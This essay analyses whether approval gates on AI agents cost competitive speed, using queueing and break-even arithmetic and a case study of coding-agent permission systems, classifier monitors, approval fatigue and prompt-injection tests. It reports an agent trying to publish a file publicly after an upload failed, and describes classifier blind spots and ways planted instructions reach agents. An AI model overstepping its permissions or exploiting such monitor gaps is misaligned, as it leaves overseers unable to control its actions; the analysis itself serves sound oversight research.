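# Does oversight friction lose races? The speed cost of approval gates in competitive AI deployment

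## The claim that approval steps lose races, and the arithmetic behind it

An approval gate is a check that an AI system must pass before it may act, or before its developer may release it. For example, a coding agent stops and asks the programmer before deleting a directory. A broker's computer compares an order with a credit limit before sending it to the exchange. A regulator reads the trial data before a company may sell a medical device. Oversight friction is the time and effort that such checks take.

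Critics of approval gates argue that if two firms, armies or laboratories do the same thing and one waits for permission, the other gets there first and takes the customers or the target. On this view, gates don't last, because careful operators either drop them or lose to competitors who never had them. Defenders answer that gates stop failures, and that a bad failure causes far more delay than the checks do.

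Most of this disagreement is about how long the check takes, how often it stops something harmful, how bad that harm would have been, and whether anybody is actually racing. The arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand, and it helps show where each side is right.

### Kinds of gate, and two kinds of cost

At a human approval gate, a person decides whether to allow each action. An automated gate instead uses a rule, a test or a classifier (a program that sorts actions into allowed and forbidden), which can take anywhere from microseconds to hours for a long test suite. With a human veto, the system acts without waiting for approval unless a supervisor stops it. This adds no delay while the supervisor stays silent, but it protects people only if the supervisor can notice and react before the action takes effect.

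In a staged rollout, the developer releases the product to a small share of users or machines first, and to the rest only if no fault appears. The first group gets the product without delay but carries most of the risk. Review after the fact lets every action through and inspects it later. It can prevent a harm from being repeated but not from happening the first time, so it depends on someone being able to reverse what happened.

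Gate delay is the time between a proposed action and the decision to allow or block it. It differs from lost throughput, the fall in the number of actions completed per hour, though people often confuse the two. If a review takes ten minutes and the agent does other work while it waits, each action happens ten minutes later, but the day's total stays the same.

Throughput falls when the agent can't continue without an answer, or when requests arrive faster than reviewers can decide them. A ten-minute delay loses a race decided by reaction time, but it may make no difference in one decided by who finishes more work this quarter.

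### Where the argument comes from

The fullest statement of the case against approval steps is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the pseudonymous independent writer Gwern. It argues against a proposal that Holden Karnofsky, then known mainly as a charity evaluator, made in 2011. Karnofsky distinguished between "tools" and "agents". Both work out the best action, but a tool displays it to a user, while an agent executes it. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which suggests a route and lets the driver decide whether to take it. If advanced AI stayed a tool, a person would approve everything it brought about.

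Gwern thinks this arrangement cannot last, partly for economic reasons. As everything around the person gets faster, the person becomes the slowest step. Buyers also want results more than advice, since even an excellent stock tip is useless to them if it is good for only a few microseconds. The essay's best example is "advanced chess", in which a human and a chess program play as a team. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the humans mostly picked among the program's suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided who won, so the human check had begun to make the team worse.

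But chess is about the most favorable case for the argument, because a developer can test a chess program over millions of games and a lost game does no serious harm.

The essay's other argument, about intelligence, is that systems that choose which data to study, how long to compute and which experiment to run next learn better than systems that passively take what they are given. That may well be true, but nearly all of those choices happen inside the computer during training, where an approval gate on payments, orders or weapons doesn't affect them. The argument is therefore much weaker against agents that need approval before acting on the outside world than against tools that make no choices.

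Gwern also offers what the essay calls a trivial proof that an agent can never do worse than a tool, because it can always reduce itself to one by taking no action except to communicate. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn where acting does not help. Nobody has that data for rare and ruinous mistakes, so the agent would learn to hold back only after making the mistake the gate was there to prevent.

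The vocabulary of tempo comes from Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot. *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (Boyd, 2018), a posthumous edition of his briefing slides, describes a contest as a race between loops of observation, orientation, decision and action, now known as OODA loops. Boyd argues that to win, one should run the loop faster than the adversary or, better yet, get inside the adversary's loop, because the slower side acts on an outdated picture of the situation and falls into confusion. Slightly East of New's *The OODA Loop and Lean* describes how Boyd carried the idea into business by studying Toyota's production system to understand how the firm could get inside the loops of much larger and better-financed American competitors.

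Boyd's work gives critics of approval gates only weak support, even though a gate sits between decision and action and so lengthens the loop. INFORMS's *OODA Loop* (2010) says that people often reduce his work to "the shorter OODA loop always wins", although he abhorred such simplifications. His mechanism works by confusing an opponent who watches and reacts, and a hospital's scheduling program has no such opponent. Grant Hammond, who edited Boyd's slides, writes in his introduction that rapidity for Boyd included knowing when to slow down. The forces that Boyd admired stayed fast because commanders settled their intent in advance and left subordinates to act within it, which is a form of approval given once for a whole class of actions instead of once per action.

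Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, extends the claim from single contests to populations. Natural selection has three conditions: variation among individuals, retention (later versions resemble earlier ones) and differential fitness (some variants spread faster than others). Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that AI systems will meet all three. In his illustrative story, people at first check AI outputs carefully. After months or years without a correction, "oversight will be removed in the name of efficiency", and companies and countries that resist this lose out to those that accept it.

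The first two conditions are easy to grant. The argument depends on the third, the empirical claim that less supervised systems spread faster even after their failures are counted. Hendrycks supports it with the history of the field, which moved from chess programs with explicit rules to neural networks that nobody can fully inspect. That history shows that buyers preferred performance to transparency, but not that firms without approval steps beat firms with them. An AI system that bankrupts its owner won't spread far. Hendrycks also allows that coordination on an unprecedented scale could stop the process.

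The drift he predicted has happened. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes agents that work with only limited or intermittent human oversight as part of the mainstream in software, business and personal errands. But adoption alone doesn't show whether the operators who loosened their gates gained by it.

### Tools and agents may not want the same job

All three versions of the argument assume that the supervised and unsupervised systems compete for the same prize, but they may specialise instead. Much of the computation behind a modern assistant goes into training a large network to predict text from a fixed body of data. Further training then turns that network into something that converses or acts. On this view, the intelligence is expensive to train but sits in a component that takes no actions. Agency is a layer on top, to which an operator can add whatever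 approval gates the job needs. This description fits today's systems less well than it fit the chatbots of 2022, because laboratories now spend more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and reward.

The economic version of the reply has held up better. A hospital can buy one program that reads scans for a radiologist and another that books appointments by itself, and neither drives out the other. There are also intermediate options between giving advice and acting freely. Trading programs, for example, send orders without human approval but within tight limits. Gwern also lists a dissenter, Eric Drexler, who grants the benefits of agency in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) but still expects narrow tools to win out economically.

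So the claim about races applies only to jobs where a gated system competes with an ungated one and the buyer pays for speed. There are still plenty of such jobs, and for them it matters how much the gate slows the system.

### What a review step does to speed

The standard tool is Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 to show why adding processors helps less than people hope. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, applies it to human judgement in AI-assisted work. Let r be the share of the original time that review takes, and let everything else become s times faster. Then

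speed-up of the whole = 1 / (r + (1 − r)/s)

Take an illustrative case in which review took 20% of the original time and the rest becomes 10 times faster. The new total is 0.20 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the old one, so the whole runs about 3.6 times faster. If the rest took no time at all, the total would still be 0.20, and the speed-up could never exceed 5. Gwern uses the same reasoning for a trading system in which a human overseer accounts for half of the delay: it can never run more than twice as fast as it does now. (The essay also puts the most that one can gain from eliminating a 10% step at 10%. The exact figure is 11%.)

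The comparison with a rival is more alarming than the ceiling. Suppose a rival does the same work but never reviews anything. Before automation, it needs 0.80 of the careful firm's time, so it is 1.25 times as fast. If the work becomes 10 times faster, the rival needs 0.08 of that original time and the careful firm needs 0.28, which makes the rival 3.5 times as fast. At 100 times faster, they need 0.008 and 0.208, and the rival is 26 times as fast. The critics are right that a gate of fixed length takes up a larger share of the careful firm's time each time the AI improves, which is the core of their case.

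However, the argument holds only for work that AI speeds up from end to end. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), on AI agents in chip design, applies the same formula to a project that AI speeds up only in part. If writing the design takes 20% of the project, a generator that is 20 times faster speeds up the whole project by a factor of only 1.235. A rival that skips review is still held back wherever other steps are slow. Liang gives the example of drug discovery, where an AI might design a perfect drug in seconds but the clinical trials would still take years. A two-week review before a five-year trial adds less than 1% to the total time.

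The formula also assumes that steps happen one after another. *Between Spark and Silicon* points out that real workflows don't run that way, and that a faster generator may save no time if its output was already ready before a mandatory review slot. If a committee meets only on Thursdays, finishing on Monday instead of Wednesday doesn't bring the decision forward. The 26-to-1 rival is a limiting case, because actual gains tend to fall short of the formula. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) measured how much faster groups of AI agents finish a job than one agent does, and found that the speed-up stayed well below Amdahl's bound even on tasks that split up cleanly.

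An operator can also reduce r. If a person reviews one action in ten, the average review share in the example falls from 0.20 to 0.02, and the whole runs 10 times faster instead of 3.6. Nine actions in ten then go unreviewed, so effective oversight depends on choosing the right ones to review. Machine-checkable standards help more. Liang assumes that verification effort grows with the amount of output, except where formal proofs and automated tests break that link. Code with a good test suite largely escapes the limit, but strategy, design and prose do not.

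### The queue in front of the reviewer

Amdahl's law treats the length of a review as fixed. In practice, a request also has to wait, and the wait depends on how busy the reviewer is. Review capacity is the number of decisions a reviewer can make per hour with due care. Suppose, again as an illustration, that requests arrive at random and one reviewer can handle 30 an hour, spending an average of two minutes on each. If review times vary as the simplest textbook model assumes (many short, a few long), the mean turnaround in minutes, including both waiting and review, is 60 divided by the spare capacity per hour.

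| Requests per hour | Mean turnaround | Average number waiting or under review | Share taking over 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4 minutes | 1 | 2% |
| 24 | 10 minutes | 4 | 22% |
| 27 | 20 minutes | 9 | 47% |
| 29 | 60 minutes | 29 | 78% |

At 30 an hour the queue grows without limit.

When the volume rises by about a fifth, from 24 to 29 requests, the turnaround rises sixfold, even though the reviewer works as fast as before. The hour that operators complain about consists of two minutes of judgement and 58 minutes of waiting. A second reviewer sharing the queue would cut the hour to under three minutes, so much of the delay that critics blame on oversight results from a decision about staffing.

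Variation in review times makes queues worse. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model people reviewing AI drafts, using the classical result that the average wait is a congestion factor times a variability factor times the average job length. If every review took exactly two minutes, the 60 minutes in the table would be 31. Bartolucci and Vivo argue that AI assistance tends to make job lengths more variable. Most drafts need only a quick look, but some errors slip through and return later to the same people as long repair jobs. The average human time per task can then fall while the queue gets longer. The result is theoretical, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

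No staffing plan can keep up with demand that grows forever. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proves that with fixed review time and steadily growing demand, an institution can keep its backlog bounded only if the share of cases it admits to review falls towards zero. If requests double every year and the number of reviewers stays the same, a gate that covered every request at the start covers about 3% of them after five years.

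The operator then has to choose which 3% goes to people. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that automated policy handle low-risk, reversible actions, and that people handle those that are high-impact, irreversible, novel or uncertain. When the load exceeds what reviewers can sustain, it recommends slowing the system down, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) instead has the model refer a case to a person when it cannot settle on one answer. When reviewers reach capacity, the system shortens their queue by tolerating a higher error rate and referring fewer cases.

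### When a gate pays

To compare those mistakes with the time saved, one needs both in the same units. A gate is worth having when

chance of harm × catch rate × loss > review cost + value of harmless actions blocked + expected cost of delay

The catch rate is the share of harmful actions that the gate stops. The false-block rate, which determines the middle term on the right, is the share of harmless actions that the gate stops. The expected cost of delay is the ordinary cost of waiting, plus the added chance of losing the contest multiplied by what the contest is worth.

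The numbers in this example are invented. One action in 1,000 would cause a $50,000 loss, and the gate catches 80% of these, so it saves an average of $40 per action. Each review takes two minutes of a reviewer's time at $90 an hour, which costs $3. A false-block rate of 2%, on actions worth $100 each, adds $2. At 24 requests an hour the turnaround is 10 minutes, and waiting costs 50 cents a minute, which adds $5. The total cost is $10 per action, compared with the $40 saved.

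At 29 requests an hour, waiting accounts for $30 of the $35 total cost. The gate still saves slightly more than it costs, but only while the catch rate stays above 70%.

The catch rate may fall when requests pile up. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, longer review finds more errors, but each extra minute finds fewer than the last, and some errors escape however long the reviewer looks. Suppose that a tenth of harmful actions are undetectable and that each minute of review finds two-thirds of the remaining detectable ones. One minute then catches 60% of harmful actions, two minutes 80%, and three minutes 87%. If a swamped reviewer drops from two minutes to one, the turnaround at 29 requests an hour falls from an hour to about two minutes. The gate then yields about $24 per action after costs, compared with $5 at two minutes, so it makes sense for the reviewer to hurry. Bartolucci and Vivo show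 more generally that a rational reviewer under congestion lets more drafts through unchecked and spends less effort on the risky ones too. Approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests accumulate, would lower the catch rate further.

Hiring the second reviewer beats hurrying in this example. It yields about $30 per action, with both wages paid.

An operator needs to know the catch rate to do any of this, but most can't get it from their logs, which don't identify the harmful actions that nobody noticed. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests slipping known-bad actions into the approval stream and counting how many of them the reviewers stop under normal load.

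Suppose the firm is in a contest worth $1 million. At 24 requests an hour, where the gate's net benefit is $30 per action, the gate breaks even if each delayed action raises the chance of losing by 0.003 percentage points, or three percentage points over 1,000 actions. A critic of the gate therefore has to show that a thousand ten-minute delays would reduce the firm's chance of winning by at least that much. This is easy to show for a trading firm, but such an effect is very implausible for a firm bidding on a contract with a deadline a month away. The break-even rule also assumes that the rival's behaviour stays fixed, whereas formal models of races between AI developers let each side respond to the other.

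### Opponents, second chances and deadlines

Three features of a situation move the terms of this rule so much that they usually decide the answer.

Critics have the case of an adversary in mind, since an adversary turns delay into a chance of defeat. But an adversary also raises the left-hand side, because it looks for actions that will do damage, which increases the chance of harm. It disguises those actions to pass the gate, which lowers the catch rate. It can also flood the queue with requests. In the table above, five extra requests an hour turn a ten-minute gate into an hour-long one.

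Gardhouse and colleagues give a small example of this. Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, which lost money over the month, partly because employees talked the model into discounts. A second trial in Anthropic's offices went much better, with improved models and oversight tools, including a second AI agent acting as chief executive. At the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. This is a single anecdote, but the failure of oversight that had looked adequate in Anthropic's offices is a good reason to distrust catch rates that an operator has measured among friendly users.

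The size of the loss depends on recoverability, meaning how fully and cheaply an operator can undo an error. If a backup restores the deleted files for $50, the gate in the example saves 4 cents per action and costs $10, so the operator should drop it and review actions afterward. Staged rollout makes errors more recoverable where they would otherwise be hard to undo, because a fault that reaches 1% of users does roughly a hundredth of the damage, provided it appears before the next stage begins. Staging doesn't catch faults that take a year to appear. Losses from delay also vary in recoverability, since a late product can often catch up but a missed interception can't be reversed.

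An action is useful only within a certain time, its decision window. When the gate's delay exceeds that window, the gate in effect blocks every action, including harmless ones, so its false-block rate is 100%. With a 15-minute window, the reviewer in the table would let 22% of requests expire if 24 arrived per hour, and 78% if 29 did. In such a case, delay causes no loss until the deadline, when the action loses all its value. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* instead assumes that the loss rises smoothly with the wait.

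A very short window rules out human approval of each action, but other kinds of gate remain possible. An automated check may fit inside the window, a human veto may fit if the supervisor can react in time, and a person can approve a class of actions beforehand, as a commander does with the mission orders that Boyd favoured.

### Failures that end the firm

The break-even rule uses averages, which suit losses that an operator can absorb repeatedly but not bankruptcy, because a ruined firm doesn't stay in business long enough for its results to average out.

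Suppose a fast firm without gates runs a 2% risk of ruin each month, and a careful firm with gates runs a 0.2% risk. The fast firm has a 48% chance of lasting three years (0.98^36), and the careful firm has a 93% chance (0.998^36). If both care only about the average payoff, going without gates makes sense only if a fast survivor ends up worth at least about 1.9 times as much as a careful one. That is a large gap, so on these numbers the defenders of gates seem to have the stronger case.

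A careful firm may face more than one fast rival. If five fast firms each run the same 2% monthly risk of failure, and their failures are independent, the chance that all five fail within three years is under 4%. At least one therefore survives with probability 96%. The careful firm can be right about the odds each rival faces and still have to compete with a fast survivor. Even if most firms that choose speed fail because of it, the ones that remain in the market are those that succeeded. Selection can thus favour recklessness that no sensible owner would choose, which is the strongest support the arithmetic offers for Hendrycks's argument.

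The 96% assumes that the five fast firms fail independently. If they build on the same model and share its flaws, they may fail together, and in the extreme case the chance that at least one survives drops back to 48%. Over ten years, each fast firm has a 9% chance of surviving, and the chance that at least one of the five survives is 37%, unless new fast firms keep entering. The careful firm's chance of surviving that long is 79%, so it is in a much better position if it has the money to wait than if it must win soon.

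The same numbers show why firms can easily end up quietly removing oversight, as in Hendrycks's story. A firm with a 2% monthly risk of disaster has a 78% chance of getting through a year without one. At 0.2%, the chance is 98%. A year without disaster is therefore weak evidence of which kind of firm one is running, yet managers conclude from it that the checks were a waste of time.

### When other people bear the loss

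In the examples so far, the firm pays for all of its own failures. External loss, the harm from a failure that falls on people other than the operator who caused it, changes the result more than any other input. The gate in the earlier example saves $40 per action and costs $10. If the operator bears only a fifth of the $50,000 loss, the gate saves the operator only $8, so a rational operator removes it, even though it made everyone taken together $30 better off. Competition rewards the removal, just as it can reward a company that pollutes, a comparison Hendrycks draws.

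A bankrupt firm pays its victims no more than it owns, so they bear any remaining loss. Suppose each ruin among the five fast firms also injures outsiders. The chance of at least one ruin in three years is 97%, compared with 30% for five careful firms. It is therefore nearly certain that a fast firm will win and that outsiders will be injured, though possibly by a firm other than the winner.

If one firm's failure were bad enough to bring down the whole market, including the careful firm, having more fast firms would make it less likely that any of them survived. A fast firm would survive only if none of the five failed, a chance of under 3%. The careful firm's own chance of survival would fall from 93% to about the same figure, however good its gates were. To protect itself, it would then need gates on its rivals, through law, liability or agreement. Liability directly changes the break-even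 rule by putting outsiders' losses back on the left-hand side, where the operator has to count them.

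## Coding agents: asking a person, asking a classifier, or not asking

A coding agent is a language model with access to a developer's files and command line, which it uses to edit a program, run it, read the errors and try again. Software work accounts for nearly half of the actions that agents take through Anthropic's public programming interface, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, so developers have had more practice with approval gates for AI than most people. Many of them have given up on human approval, even though the conditions for it look good. Usually nobody is attacking, no deadline falls within seconds, and a developer can often restore a damaged file.

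### How an agent gets permission

A coding agent works in a loop. The developer types a request, and the model responds with a tool call, a structured request to read or change a file or run a command. The program around the model, called the harness, executes the call, refuses it, or prompts the developer to allow or deny it. The harness then passes the result back to the model, which produces the next call. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) notes that a session can go through hundreds of these rounds.

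Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked before running a command or changing a file. Developers who tired of this could start the program with a setting that turned the prompts off, or confine the agent to a sandbox, a walled-off part of the machine. The sandbox is safe but breaks jobs that need the network or files outside it.

Auto mode is a newer alternative that puts an automated gate in place of most prompts. It became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the harness handles each call:

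1. It allows tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and searches, along with actions that match narrow rules the user has written. It sets aside broad rules, such as one that permits any Python command, because they would let almost anything through.
2. It allows edits to files inside the project, since developers normally keep earlier versions and can reverse a bad change.
3. It sends everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, to a classifier, which is itself a language model.

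The classifier first gives a bare yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. A second stage runs only if the first flags the call, and it reviews the same material with step-by-step reasoning. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but none of the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. It doesn't receive the results of commands either, because a web page or file may contain planted instructions. A separate program scans those results and warns the agent about anything suspicious.

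When the classifier blocks a call, the agent gets the reason and an instruction to find a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness stops and prompts the developer. Anthropic gives an example from its own offices in which a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and the agent tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier blocked the attempt and the developer got a prompt.

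### What people and the classifier catch

To compare the classifier with human approval, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran.

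The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. The testers refused only six commands that the classifier allowed. If both had reviewed every command, they would have stopped 943, raising the catch rate by about half a percentage point over the classifier alone.

With over a thousand testers, chance can't explain such a gap. But the testers were working on somebody else's code in a disposable environment, where approving a bad command had no consequences for them. A developer with a live customer database would probably read more carefully. However, the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which tends to make people more careful than usual. The 13.6% is therefore a doubtful estimate of how developers behave at work, and probably too low for those with a lot at stake.

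The study also reports evidence of approval fatigue. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, not the same people over time. Testers who approve prompts without reading them reach the fiftieth sooner, so part of the drop may reflect which testers got that far, unless the vendor randomly assigned when the dangerous command appeared.

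"Clearly dangerous" commands should also be the easiest for a classifier to catch. Actions that go further than the user wanted, taken while the agent is trying to help, are harder. Anthropic had earlier tested the classifier on 52 such "overeager" actions from its employees' real sessions, and it missed about nine (17%). With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. A user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

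Some of those 52 actions were collected because an employee had refused them, so attentive people do catch actions of this kind, although nobody measured how often. Anthropic says that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request carefully.

The classifier blocks very little harmless work. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, its first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But adding the second stage also lets through more of the overeager actions, of which the first stage alone missed only 6.6%.

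Results from deliberate attacks are harder to credit to the gate. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, planted hostile instructions in material that agents would read, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against the three Claude models it tested in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded even with all prompts turned off and no classifier, so the gate had almost nothing to stop. The same evaluation's results for Codex, OpenAI's competing agent, are more informative about automated gates. An automated reviewer cut successful attacks on Codex from 19% to just under 6%, although OpenAI has since released a new version.

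Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety system had flagged between May and June 2026. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the approval method caused the difference, because developers may choose manual approval for riskier jobs. Also, if the safety system flags auto mode sessions for milder problems, the 2.4% would be low even if the classifier worked poorly.

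Nearly all of these figures come from the company that sells the product, which earns more when agents run for longer. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a commentary that shares the announcement's title, he notes that 11% of the dangerous commands would have got through, and asks for independent confirmation of the results on planted instructions. His example is a software package whose instructions tell the agent to fetch some files before running the tests, using a tool that secretly copies the user's data. He doubts any classifier could stop this, and would prefer to run agents where they have no access to anything they could badly damage or leak.

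### Why developers stop reading the prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many click by reflex. The approval rate alone can't show this, because if one action in 1,000 were harmful, even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of actions. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them before it starts work, which is a better clue. Some of those rejections must be about taste rather than danger, but they show that developers do object when a question seems to need their judgement.

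Developers seem to review an agent's code more carefully than its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Those who knew of security or privacy incidents or worrying practices did this more often than those who didn't, so a lack of warnings doesn't seem to be the problem. The sample was not representative, and the answers were self-reported.

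Reading the prompt may not help much anyway. Zhong and colleagues describe a developer who approves an ordinary command to build a program, without knowing that the project depends on a malicious package. During the build, the package reads the developer's login key and alters the command-line settings, but the prompt shows only the build command. Zhong and colleagues count this as a failure of information, because neither the person nor the agent can tell from the text of a command what it will do to the files.

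Many users bypass approval prompts. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off. As of June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written rules that allow some shell commands without asking, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. If users in the other three quarters of sessions caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, as the testers did, human approval would catch only about 10% overall.

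A user's standing permission may also be weak evidence of what that user wants. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approvals can reflect fatigue rather than a settled preference, so a tool shouldn't turn them into a lasting rule.

Some users who turn off approval prompts still supervise the agent. In Anthropic's analysis of millions of interactions, reported by The Decoder, new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with roughly 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. Over the same range, the share of work steps that users interrupted rose from about 5% to 9%. In effect, experienced users stop approving actions in advance and instead interrupt the agent when they object, which is too late when a single command deletes a directory.

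If a reviewer's attention runs out, asking less often could make a system safer. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 example actions and a reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests and then gets steadily worse. When the system sent every action to the reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the 64% it scored as riskiest, 42% got through. The result depends on the assumed rate of fatigue, which Turan did not measure in real people, and it doesn't show what share of actions a real team should send for review.

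### Letting users write the rules

Another way to spare people's attention is to have them decide in advance what an agent may do. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this on 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions, such as answering email and booking a ride to the airport. Eleven were necessary for the tasks. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

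Participants in the first group approved or denied every action. In the second group, a classifier allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. Participants in the third group wrote four standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approves every action | Classifier refers some | User writes rules |
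|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time spent on permissions | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |

The rules protected people least, mainly because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were prompted about. This group stopped 97 of 245 overreach actions, 31 through "never" rules and 66 by answering prompts. It is unclear why these participants approved more than the others did. Perhaps writing rules made them feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but the three designs differ in too many ways to tell.

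In the classifier group, Yan's classifier referred all seven overreach actions to the participants, who approved them 46% of the time. If it had blocked the actions it flagged, as Claude Code's classifier does, it would have stopped all seven, but also three of the eleven necessary actions. A strict block would therefore need some way for the assistant to recover.

The classifier cut the number of prompts by 44% but total time by only 16%, because people spent longer on each prompt that remained. The time the rules saved compared with approving everything was too small to distinguish from chance. Yan expects the saving to grow over a longer day, because users write the rules only once.

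The comparison is limited because Yan later recruited extra participants for the rules group alone, so the assignment was not fully random. The rules group's shortfall against the classifier group was also not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants risked no real money or data, and some of the overreach was mild. For example, 88% of the group asked to approve each action allowed the assistant to phone the airport to confirm a flight.

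Even so, people who answered 18 plain-language prompts, each naming the data, recipient or amount involved, blocked about 60% of the overreach. Anthropic's testers, who read commands in the middle of coding work, blocked less than 14% of far more dangerous actions. The two studies differ in nearly every respect, but they suggest that human approval works better when requests are few and easy to understand.

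### How much speed the prompts cost

Anthropic's main evidence on speed is that auto mode users on its team and enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). If auto mode caused the whole difference, Amdahl's law would imply that approvals had been taking up 20% of the time, since 1/0.8 is 1.25. Auto mode probably caused only part of it, because teams that adopt a new feature early are likely to be those that already used agents most. More pull requests also don't necessarily mean more useful software.

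A much larger figure comes from a study of Anthropic's staff. The agent was waiting for a person during 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, a *Fortune* article on the study (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). If all of that time were spent waiting for approval, a rival without approval prompts could finish the same sessions five times faster.

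Most of this waiting is probably not for approvals. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* lists instructions, decisions and feedback, as well as approvals, among the things agents wait for. By August, auto mode was the default for all of Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code, so recent sessions there can't have spent much time waiting for somebody to approve a command. Elapsed time may also include nights. An agent that finishes at six in the evening and gets its next task at nine the next morning has waited 15 hours, even though it didn't need approval for anything.

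Much of a coding agent's idle time is likely spent waiting for its user to decide what to do next. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people typically make most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude makes most of the decisions about how to do it. An automated gate can approve commands in the user's place, but the user still has to decide what to build.

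A high waiting share also doesn't mean the work is going slowly. An employee who can keep up with two agents but opens ten will leave eight waiting, which raises the waiting share even though nothing takes longer than before. This seems to describe Anthropic fairly well, since human attention is scarce there with or without approval prompts. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, agents working interactively with employees worked six hours for every hour of human work. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

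Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that the same study followed 192 engineers who adopted coding agents and 74 who did not, and that the adopters' code output rose sharply. That measures the effect of having an agent, not of removing its approval gates. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public when it published the study. NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why* notes the study's caveats that more code isn't necessarily better code and that many of Anthropic's practices wouldn't carry over to the wider economy.

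The most important comparison for races is between auto mode and no gate at all, and Anthropic has not published one for speed. The slowdown looks small, because reads and edits within the project skip the classifier, most other calls need only a one-word answer from it, and about one harmless call in 250 has to take another route. A rival that has switched the prompts off therefore has very little advantage over a team in auto mode, though it may well pull ahead of a team that waits for human approval.

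### Whether the gates pay

These measured catch rates can replace the invented 80% in the earlier break-even example, where one action in 1,000 would cause a loss of $50,000, an average of $50 per action. Before costs, human approval at the testers' catch rate saves $6.80 of this and the classifier saves $44.50. The other catch rates give a range:

| Gate | Catch rate | Saved per action, before costs |
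|---|---|---|
| Testers after 50 or more prompts | 5% | $2.50 |
| All testers | 13.6% | $6.80 |
| Yan's participants, approving every action | 59.6% | $29.80 |
| Classifier on real overeager actions | 83% | $41.50 |
| Classifier on planted dangerous commands | 89% | $44.50 |

The people in Yan's experiment who approved every action took about eight seconds over each, which costs 20 cents at $90 an hour. If waiting costs 50 cents a minute, human approval at the testers' catch rate saves more than it costs if the average wait is below about 13 minutes. But the classifier saves over six times as much and hardly makes the agent wait. People would have to catch more than 80% of harmful actions to match it, and they caught far fewer in both studies.

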